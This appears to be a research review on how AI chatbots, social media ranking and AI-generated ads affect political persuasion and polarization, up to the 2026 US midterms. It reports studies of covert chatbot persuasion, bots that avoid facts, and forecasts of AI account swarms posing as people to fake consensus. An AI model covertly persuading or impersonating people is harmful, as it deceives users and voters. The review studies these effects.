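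Two experiments compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material. In the first, which had 5,198 participants, some people talked with a chatbot about letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy. Both raised support by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that gain remained five weeks later. In the second, which had 5,267 participants and covered three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

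This conflicts with Waldron's statement that the pro-Harris bot was about four times as effective as the presidential ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen and colleagues made the fairer comparison because they randomly assigned people to see an ad or talk to a bot. However, they told their bots to build rapport and listen, and the British study suggests that presenting many facts would have worked better. They also used models from 2024 and early 2025.

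To find out whether people would talk to a bot voluntarily, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to a conversation. They got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. If the lasting effect is 5 points, one conversation in twenty wins a supporter, so each supporter costs about $74. Paying people a dollar to take part lowered that cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company lowered it to $48. They estimated that winning a supporter with video ads costs $100.

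That last figure strongly favors the chatbot because it assumes that an ad keeps only 1 percent of its experimental effect in the real world, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median guess was 14 percent. At that rate, winning a supporter costs about $7 through ads and roughly seven to ten times as much through the chatbot.

Ads also reach people who don't want to hear from a campaign. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, only 73 sent the bot more than one message. AI has made persuasive conversation cheap to produce, but campaigns still have to spend almost as much as before to get voters' attention.

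A campaign might try to avoid the problem by hiding its persuasion inside a chatbot that people already use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on the policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect. The covert effect did not clearly grow over that time.

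### People who hear both sides

The classic experiments on competing messages predate AI. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments about two issues: a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some people read one side's argument, some read both sides' arguments, and some read the same argument more than once.

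When readers saw strong arguments from both sides, the arguments largely offset each other, and readers ended up between the positions that each would have produced alone. When a strong argument was paired with a weak one, the strong one had more influence, and the weak one could even reduce support for its own side. An argument's quality mattered more than how often it was repeated.

This is good evidence for the cancellation view, provided that the arguments are equally strong. Giving both sides access to AI should help make them so, because a campaign with poor writers can now produce the best available case for its position. But AI can't make a bad case good, so two equally capable bots may not cancel out if the facts favor one side.

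The finding on repetition is compatible with the AI trials, in which more claims meant more persuasion, because the bots made different claims while Chong and Druckman repeated the same argument. Hundreds of AI-written variants of one ad might therefore be little more persuasive than the ad alone, even if one long conversation with a bot is very persuasive.

Timing also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the message they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion they had formed.

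The fading that Lin and colleagues measured suggests how much timing could matter with AI. Suppose two opposing bots each move a voter 3 points. If she talks to both on the same evening, the net effect is about zero. If she talks to one a month before the election and the other the day before, the earlier bot's effect has shrunk to 1 point and the later bot is 2 points ahead. Both campaigns would want to speak last, so they might crowd their conversations into the final week, where the effects would mostly cancel. This would resemble the late spending that Nasim and Fay found stable with their numerical voters.

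Very few AI trials test such a sequence. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned half of their American participants to each candidate's bot, so the two bots competed for the sample as a whole, but no participant heard from both. Each person also got only one side's case in Chen and colleagues' study, in the comparison with expert humans, and in the covert trial. Adding two separately measured effects is a reasonable first guess about what happens when a person hears both sides, but it could be wrong in either direction. A rebuttal might expose a false claim, or a voter who hears 74 claims from two bots might ignore them all.

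### Whether opposing arguments push people away

Much of the belief in repulsion comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news stories. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did.

Later researchers mostly failed to replicate the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found that participants generally moved toward the facts, even when the facts hurt their own side. Guess and Coppock's experiments had similar results.

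AI trials are a harder test because a chatbot argues for longer and replies to objections. One of the clearest results comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalize psychedelic drugs. The chatbot argued for legalization with strong opponents and against it with strong supporters. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 15 points toward legalization on a 100-point scale and strong supporters moved nearly 6 points away from it, which brought the two groups about 20 points closer together.

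Repulsion should have pushed these people away from the bot's position, since they started about as far from it as the scale allows. There were only 99 strong opponents, and psychedelics don't divide Americans by party as sharply as Trump does. But Trump and Harris supporters also moved toward the opposing candidate. In the comparison with expert humans, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. In the covert trial, the effect was no weaker among people with strong views.

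On average, then, people move toward the opposing view when an AI argues for it. A minority may still move away from it, and in some of Axelrod and colleagues' simulations a small minority of extremists was enough to polarize the population. Even so, the evidence fits the attraction row of the earlier two-person example much better than the repulsion row.

However, bots can also reduce support for the candidate they promote. In Poland, supporters of the right-wing candidate Karol Nawrocki moved about 3 points away from him after talking with a pro-Nawrocki bot that avoided facts. Some of this may be a statistical artifact, since people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up. The result also fits Chong and Druckman's finding that weak arguments can backfire.

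A campaign can also weaken a rival's bot without answering its arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

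The warning reduced the persuasion effect by 28 percent, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People still moved toward the chatbot's position on average, so even a source that seemed hostile did not repel them. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. People who had read the warning also wrote more, argued more, and were less willing to use AI in this way again.

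If both parties regularly called the other's AI biased, each party's AI would become somewhat less persuasive to the other's voters. It would still work on people who already agreed with it. The 28 percent figure may not fully apply to a campaign's own bot, because voters would know which candidate it favors without a warning.

### Messages fitted to the person

Campaigns often expect AI to make microtargeting much more powerful. But tailoring messages gains little if one argument works best on nearly everyone, so the case for microtargeting requires that people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that some earlier research disputes that they do, although most scholars think microtargeting works.

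Two trials found little gain from personalizing AI arguments. In Poland, when Lin and colleagues told rival bots not to personalize their arguments, the bots left voters about 8 points apart instead of 10, a difference well within the margin of error. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic AI messages on controversial American issues with personalized messages and with interactive ones. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than the generic messages. Earlier studies found an advantage for personalized ChatGPT messages on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving, so the benefit may depend on the subject.

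The result on interactive messages also matters for cost. If a good generic message does about as well as a conversation, a campaign can put it in an ordinary ad instead of coaxing voters into talking with a bot. Both sides could do this, and it would remove part of the barrier that Chen and colleagues found.

The choice of audience may affect polarization more than any change in wording.

### Which camp each bot reaches

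Lin and colleagues' American results provide a rough estimate of how much opposing bots would change the opinion gap. Suppose the Harris camp starts at 10 on the scale and the Trump camp at 90, a gap of 80 points, and each bot talks about policy and reaches only the opposing camp. By Waldron's figures, the Harris camp would move up 1.5 points and the Trump camp down 3.9, so the gap would shrink by 5.4 points. By the figures in Science News, it would shrink by about 6.

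Each bot seems to have slightly strengthened the preferences of its own candidate's supporters. The supplement implies that the two bots left Trump-leaning voters about 4.5 points apart when they discussed policy. If the pro-Harris bot accounts for 3.9 of those points, the pro-Trump bot strengthened these voters' preference by about 0.6. The same subtraction for Harris-leaning voters, 3.1 minus 1.5, gives 1.6 for the pro-Harris bot. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) likewise reports that bots slightly strengthened the preferences of people who already agreed with them.

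| Who talks with each bot | Harris camp | Trump camp | Opinion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Only the opposing camp | 11.5 | 86.1 | 74.6 |
| Only its own camp | 8.4 | 90.6 | 82.2 |
| Both camps, if the effects add up | 9.9 | 86.7 | 76.8 |

Every row uses the same tools, and only the audience differs. When the bots talk to people who already support their side, the gap widens by about 2 points, which is small enough that the true change might be zero.

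The individual rows are less reliable than the difference between them. The American experiment had no group that discussed something neutral, and people near the end of a scale tend to move toward the middle when they answer again, whatever they have heard. This drift would exaggerate the effect on opponents and hide some of the effect on supporters. It would not change the comparison between the two audiences, because the experiment assigned people to bots at random. If each bot reaches only its own side's supporters, the gap ends up 7.6 points wider than if each reaches only the other side's.

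In practice, each bot would reach a mixture. If a share r of each camp's conversations is with the opposing bot, the gap changes by

−5.4r + 2.2(1 − r)

This is zero when r is about 0.29, so two equally equipped campaigns would narrow the gap if at least three in ten conversations crossed party lines. If warnings about bias cut the effect on opponents by 28 percent but did not change the effect on supporters, the threshold would rise to about 36 percent.

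Whether campaigns would reach that share depends on whose votes they can gain. Talking with the pro-Harris bot made people about 2 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, and the pro-Trump bot's effect was about 1.4 points. Neither effect differed clearly between Harris and Trump supporters. The gains among opponents came from changed preferences, while those among supporters came from a higher stated likelihood of voting at all, which each bot raised by about 2.5 points in its own camp. Neither bot had a clear effect on opponents' stated likelihood of voting.

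A campaign could therefore gain about as many votes from a conversation with a supporter as from one with an opponent, and supporters are probably much more willing to talk to its bot. But an opponent who switches also takes a vote from the rival, so a campaign in a close race has good reason to pursue both. I still expect well under half of voluntary conversations to cross party lines, so the threshold of three in ten looks hard to reach.

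For now, the number of conversations matters more than the mixture. If people in each camp responded to the opposing bot at the rate Chen and colleagues saw with their paid offer, just under 1 percent would have a real conversation, and the gap would narrow by about 0.05 points. After a month, about 0.02 points of that reduction would remain.

### Feelings about the other side

Lin and colleagues also asked how warmly people felt toward the parties or their voters. In the United States, feelings toward Democrats and Republicans were the same whichever bot people had talked to. The bots shifted candidate preferences, at least briefly, without affecting partisan dislike.

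Feelings did change in the other two countries. After talking with the Conservative leader's bot, Canadians felt about 4 points warmer toward the Conservatives and about 2 points cooler toward the Liberals than after talking with the Liberal leader's bot. In Poland, feelings toward each candidate's voters differed by about 5 points depending on which bot people had talked with.

Every participant talked to only one of the two bots, so these differences could mean that a bot warmed people toward its own side or that the rival bot cooled them. If bots mostly warm people, a voter who hears both should end up friendlier to both sides, but if they mostly cool people, she should end up more hostile. The Canadian data fit warming better. People who already dislike a party have little room to dislike it more, yet the difference in warmth toward the Conservatives was about 7 points among people who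 started out cold toward them and only about 1 point among those who started out warm.

In another trial, described in Argyle, Bail and colleagues' *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), an AI assistant suggested messages to one of two opponents in a divisive online conversation, who could accept, edit or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views in public. Their policy positions did not change.

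In the earlier formula, h was negative here because the AI's messages made people more tolerant. But the assistant was meant to improve the conversation, and Lin and colleagues had told their bots to be positive and respectful. A campaign that wants votes may give its bot different instructions. If real voters reward statements that attack an enemy, as El and Zou's simulated voters did, campaigns may soon stop using polite bots.

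## Studies of outrage and amplification on social media

On social media, readers' reactions to a message also determine how many other people see it. Most large platforms use engagement ranking, which orders a feed by how likely the user is to click, reply to or share each post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

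Critics of ranking systems fear a feedback loop. Suppose a Democrat posts that Republicans are wrecking the country. Angry readers share the post or reply to it, so the ranking system shows it to more people. The author notices the likes and writes the next post in the same tone. Some Republicans see the posts and answer in kind, which starts the same process on their side.

Only the last step is escalation. The first three could make both camps more hostile even if neither ever read the other's posts.

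### Words that spread

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, in which Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words such as "hate", which express a feeling and a moral judgment at once. Each additional such word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, so a tweet with three would get about 73 percent more than one with none. Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker and less consistent links with sharing.

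Whether positive or negative moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets depended on the topic. Negative words were associated with more retweets on climate change, but on same-sex marriage each negative word was associated with 13 percent fewer retweets and each positive word with nearly twice as many. Most tweets about same-sex marriage were positive at the time, so people may share whichever emotion already dominates a topic. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased sharing more among people on the tweeter's own side than among opponents.

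Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results with the original data and then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, and in only one after the researchers added the original study's control variables. They also tested an absurd alternative, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six sets, and in five sets the count predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words alone did.

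*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reported a large preregistered replication in which each moral-emotional word was associated with 15 percent more sharing. The average across the available studies was 12 percent, so the association is probably real but smaller than first estimated. Burton and colleagues' other objection still applies, because a consistent correlation doesn't show that the words cause the sharing. People who write angrily may also have different followers and write about different events.

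### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues separated the effect of ranking from users' choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking system picked for each person. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then judged both sets, mixed in random order.

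The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading ranked tweets, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

Users valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall, but valued the ranked political tweets less. People evidently react to some political posts that they would rather not see.

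A later study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), complicates this explanation. It found that political posts on X, formerly Twitter, drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues measured hostility by asking readers whether the author was expressing animosity, while Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to look for at least four of eight attitudes, such as opposition to bipartisanship or support for partisan violence. The platform's ranking system may also have changed between the studies. Although Twitter's ranking favored angry political tweets in early 2023, anger may not always earn more engagement.

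### How likes teach outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined the third step in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), using 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom officers dragged off a plane. When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer.

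The same researchers tested cause and effect in two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network and then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. On the first choice, participants who had seen a feed that was three-quarters outraged picked outrage by about five to one, while most of those who had seen only neutral tweets picked the neutral one. In the first experiment, outrage always earned more likes, and both groups chose it more often as they went along. This is clear evidence that people can learn outrage from likes, although the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

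Together, the figures suggest that the feedback loop between outrage and sharing is slow for an ordinary user. Each extra moral-emotional word is associated with about 12 percent more sharing. If small increases in feedback have proportionally small effects, 12 percent more feedback would raise the next day's outrage by about a third of one percent. The loop could be much faster for a politician whose angry post gets fifty times the usual response.

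Ranking can also make a feed angrier without changing how anyone writes, by showing angry authors to more readers and calm authors to fewer.

Feedback mattered less in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. Users there seem to follow the local norm, so hiding like counts might do little to calm them.

### Whether the other side answers

Evidence for the fourth step is thin. In one relevant study, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they wrote their tweets, and asked other people to judge the same tweets. The judges consistently saw more outrage than the users reported. Carriere's *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* summarizes further experiments in which feeds full of tweets that people tend to misjudge in this way increased affective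 polarization.

A misreading of this kind could start a fight that neither side intended, but none of these studies measured whether a hostile post that reached the other side made that side's replies harsher. Moral-emotional posts spread mostly among people who already agree, so the opponents who might reply often won't see them. In Leonard and colleagues' data on Congress, each party's own momentum explained more of its polarization than its reaction to the other party did. The social media evidence is likewise stronger for a feedback loop within each side than for one between them.

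### Experiments that changed people's feeds

An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, provides the best evidence on whether hostile posts make people dislike the other party. It took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. A browser extension left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile political posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

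On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers equate changes of this size with about three years of the long-term rise in Americans' partisan dislike. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that nearly include zero. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not measure whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

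These results bear on h, the term in the earlier formula for the effect of all the messages on hostility. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, and about 17 of them would have been hostile without treatment. The first treatment removed roughly 15 of those and the second added roughly 4, yet the effects were similar in size. The added posts all agreed with the reader's own politics, which might have made them more effective, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell. Either way, h appears to be positive for hostile posts, and a camp can make its supporters dislike its opponents through messages that only its supporters see.

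By contrast, the 2020 election experiments, which academics ran with Facebook's owner, Meta, found that changing people's feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources from 54 to 36 percent of what people saw. After up to three months, this had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their feelings about the parties did not detectably change. A third experiment removed reshared posts and also found no detectable effect on people's opinions.

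For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 Americans in the summer of 2023 to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. They ran the study without the platform's cooperation.

| Experiment | People | Length | Change to the feed | Feelings toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer |
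| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 23% more hostile posts | 2.5 degrees cooler |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | A third less like-minded content | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | Chronological instead of ranked | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Ranked or chronological | No detectable change |

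### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues changed the content most likely to cause hostility. The other experiments changed where posts came from or how the platform ordered them, which only indirectly altered the amount of hostile content. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained more political content but less incivility than the ranked feed, and those two changes could offset each other.

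The participants' feeds also contained very different amounts of political content. About a third of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw were political, partly because the researchers excluded people whose feeds had hardly any. Political content made up about 7 percent of the median Facebook user's feed. Even a strong treatment can't do much to a feed with so little political content.

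The findings also conflict less than they appear to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, which is plausible, that limit is 2.4 degrees. Their study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the 2.1 degrees found in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

The Meta experiments may also have had an unusual comparison group. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study period to reduce election misinformation, and that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent around that time. The experiment with chronological feeds therefore compared them partly with a version of Facebook where untrustworthy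 sources temporarily received a smaller share of news views. But the emergency changes targeted misinformation, and nobody knows whether they also reduced partisan hostility.

Meta's role is another reason for some caution. The company could not block publication of the results, but it was closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

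Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching off a feed's ranking algorithm doesn't undo the effects of switching it on. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and their policy priorities became more conservative. Those who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change their views. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after they switched.

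This could explain why the Meta experiments found no change in policy opinions, since their participants had used ranked feeds for years. It doesn't explain the results on partisan dislike, because switching on X's algorithm didn't affect that either. The simplest explanation for those results is the size of the change in what people saw. Ranking made Twitter's political content moderately more hostile in Milli and colleagues' data, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts. People may also feel worse about opponents right after reading a hostile tweet, when Milli and colleagues asked them, but no longer feel that way by the time of a general survey.

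All of these experiments are limited because they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people on platforms with millions of users, which gave the people writing posts no reason to write differently. If ranking makes politics nastier mainly by changing what people post, the nastier posts appear in everyone's feed, including the chronological feeds in the control groups. Milli and colleagues note that the effect of ranking could therefore be larger than their comparison shows. Experiments that change one reader's feed at a time would miss most of the loop, if it exists.

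### Division without a ranking algorithm

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a whole platform, using language-model agents that could post, repost and follow each other. The platform had no engagement-maximizing algorithm like the one Twitter used, yet the agents sorted themselves into partisan groups, a small elite got most of the attention, and the more partisan agents gained extra reach.

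Reposting was enough to produce this result. When an agent reposted a partisan message, other agents discovered its author and followed them, so emotional reactions gradually shaped who followed whom. Gauthier and colleagues saw something similar in real users, who were still influenced by the algorithm after it was gone, through the accounts they followed.

Larooij and Törnberg also tested six reforms, and most helped only modestly. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but strengthened the advantage of extreme voices. The usual doubts about language-model agents apply, and the simulation included no campaigns trying to influence them. Still, it weakens the case that engagement ranking is a necessary part of the loop. If two parties fill a platform with AI-written posts, changing the order in which users see them may not be enough to prevent division.

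### What AI adds to the loop

AI can speed up the learning step. Ordinary users change their behavior only slightly in response to extra likes, but a campaign using AI can generate a hundred versions of a post in an afternoon and keep the one that gets the most reactions. It can also train a model on the most successful versions, as El and Zou did with simulated audiences.

If AI makes posts easier to produce, feeds could become more hostile even if people read no more than before. Under the Tullock contest, most of the extra posts might go unread. But a platform that ranks posts by engagement chooses which ones people see, and a larger supply gives it more extreme posts to choose from.

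Suppose a feed shows the 10 most engaging posts out of 100. If engagement follows a bell curve, these posts average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 posts, the top 10 average about 2.7. Milli and colleagues found that ranking raised hostility by 0.24 standard deviations. If hostility rises in proportion to engagement, ten times as many posts would raise that figure to about 0.36, even if no author became harsher and each user still read 10 posts. The calculation assumes that AI posts are as engaging and varied as human ones. If AI posts are bland, the effect would be smaller.

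Evidence on how people react to AI-made content is mixed. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied 91,452 misleading posts that X's users had flagged. The AI-generated posts were more likely to go viral, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. But they were more often entertaining and positive in tone, and slightly less believable. A joke video of a politician, for example, may spread widely without making anyone angry. The data exclude AI content that nobody flagged, including most ordinary AI-written text.

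Direct measurements of who sees each camp's AI content are scarce, but Facebook's figures for content in general are a reasonable guide. Nyhan and colleagues found that in 2020 the median user got 50 percent of their content from like-minded sources and 15 percent from opposing ones, so a little under a quarter of the content from sources with a clear leaning crossed party lines. In the estimate based on Lin and colleagues' chatbots, two equally equipped campaigns narrowed the opinion gap only if at least about three in ten conversations crossed party lines. That threshold may not apply to posts, but AI content that spreads through ordinary sharing would probably fall below it and widen the gap. The effect would be small, since cutting like-minded content by a third did not change users' opinions.

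Platforms may also amplify one side more than the other. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional media. Two campaigns with the same model and budget could therefore reach very different numbers of people on X, so their efforts might not cancel out even if their posts were equally persuasive.

### Coordinated AI accounts

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that "swarms" of AI accounts that pose as people and work together could imitate how communities behave, adapt as they go and create a false impression of consensus. This is a forecast by about 22 specialists in AI, psychology and politics, who add that the outcome isn't predetermined.

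In Brady and colleagues' learning experiments, twelve tweets from strangers were enough to change what most participants chose to post first, which suggests why a false consensus could matter. A swarm could supply both the apparent norm and the likes that reward people for following it, and so make real users angrier without persuading them of anything. If both parties had swarms, the two false majorities might cancel out each other's effect on opinion while each made its own camp harsher. No experiment has tested this with two rival swarms and real users.

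Platforms would struggle to measure the problem. State-backed operations already rotate their accounts to stay below the thresholds at which Facebook's systems flag repeat offenders, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). A low count of detected fake accounts could therefore mean that few exist or that many go undetected.

### Using AI against the loop

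Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find hostile posts, so the 2.1-degree improvement is also a measured benefit of AI. The model flagged posts from both sides, and the effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts used X about as much as the control group, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement.

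Letting users choose what they see did not reduce attacks on political opponents in a study by Milli and colleagues. The researchers built a feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It contained less hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

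Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favors posts that people in both camps like. An attack on Republicans that only Democrats enjoy would lose reach, however many likes it got, so campaigns would gain less from outrage that rouses only their base. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, this ranking weakened the link between partisanship and engagement, but it also concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

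X's Community Notes program lets users propose a short correction to a misleading post, which appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts fell by 46 percent and likes by 44 percent once a note was attached. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12 percent, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

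AI could shorten that delay and may also write better notes. In *Supernotes* (2024), De, Bakker and colleagues had a language model combine several existing notes into one and choose a version likely to appeal to people with different views. Participants preferred the result to the best human-written note about 75 percent of the time. This shows which notes readers find helpful, but not whether AI notes reduce hostility. Notes also work only on posts that somebody identifies as misleading. UTS cites an estimate that unflagged misleading material about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the material that fact-checkers flagged.

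Platforms could instead promote reliable content. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of doing this on 13,835 simulated users. Moving verified news to prominent positions increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or having celebrities endorse it. The effect of adding news was in the same direction as in a comparable study with people. The simulation measured engagement with news, not how users felt about their opponents.

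Neither campaign has much reason to soften its posts while its rival's stay harsh. A platform could remove this dilemma by changing the rewards for both at once, but it has its own interests. Bagchi and colleagues report that some Facebook employees claim the company withdrew its 2020 emergency measures to protect its growth.

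## The 2026 US midterm elections

The US midterms of November 2026 are the largest contest so far in which both parties could have used AI persuasion at scale. In 2024 they largely kept AI out of their ads. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that cycle. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that campaigns were wary because they expected a backlash from the press and the public. By 2026 many Republicans had dropped that caution. If one side's use of AI leads the other to use it, Democrats should have followed soon after.

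### The count of AI ads

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports that the group's staff found AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes. By September they were also checking the ads they track for AI visuals, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Their spending figures for each ad are estimates by AdImpact, a media-tracking firm. Greenwood gives the October figures. The post-election total comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a short notice of a report by the journalism institute Poynter.

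| Count | AI ads | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| After the election | | $187 million | 90% | | |

Based on these shares, Republican sponsors went from about 23 ads in May to about 178 in October, and Democratic sponsors went from about 6 to about 26. Republicans had four times as many ads as Democrats in May and about seven times as many from September on. Some of the growth comes from better searching, because the staff had just begun their own coding in May. But much of the growth was real, as 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the start of April.

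The final 90 percent is probably a share of spending, although Deck gives it as a share of ads. To go from 81 to 90 percent of the ads in the last three weeks, Republicans would have had to release about 200 new ones while Democrats released almost none. A 90 percent share of spending is easier to believe. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Republicans and their allies had spent $120 million by late October, which is already 88 percent of $137 million.

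Even the final total is less than 2 percent of all political ad spending, which AdImpact put at more than $10 billion in late October, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). The page for AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds* includes a projection of $11.6 billion.

The visible AI ads therefore show a build-up by one party. Democrats also ran more of them as the year went on, but they started from a very low base and increased more slowly, so it is hard to call this a race. The counting method may exaggerate the imbalance a little. It counts ads that look artificial or that reporters wrote about, and attack ads with deepfakes are the most likely to meet either criterion. A coder would not notice the use of AI in an ad with human actors and an AI-written script.

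The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from about half to about a quarter, and those ads made up 22 percent of spending in September. The true shares were probably lower, because the staff searched for disclaimers and so were more likely to find labeled ads. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Ridout and Franz, who help direct the project, attribute the lack of labels to a patchwork of state laws. Sponsors that omit the label may avoid some of the distrust that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found toward disclosed chatbots, which is one of the few reasons sponsors have for restraint.

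### Imitation within the Republican Party

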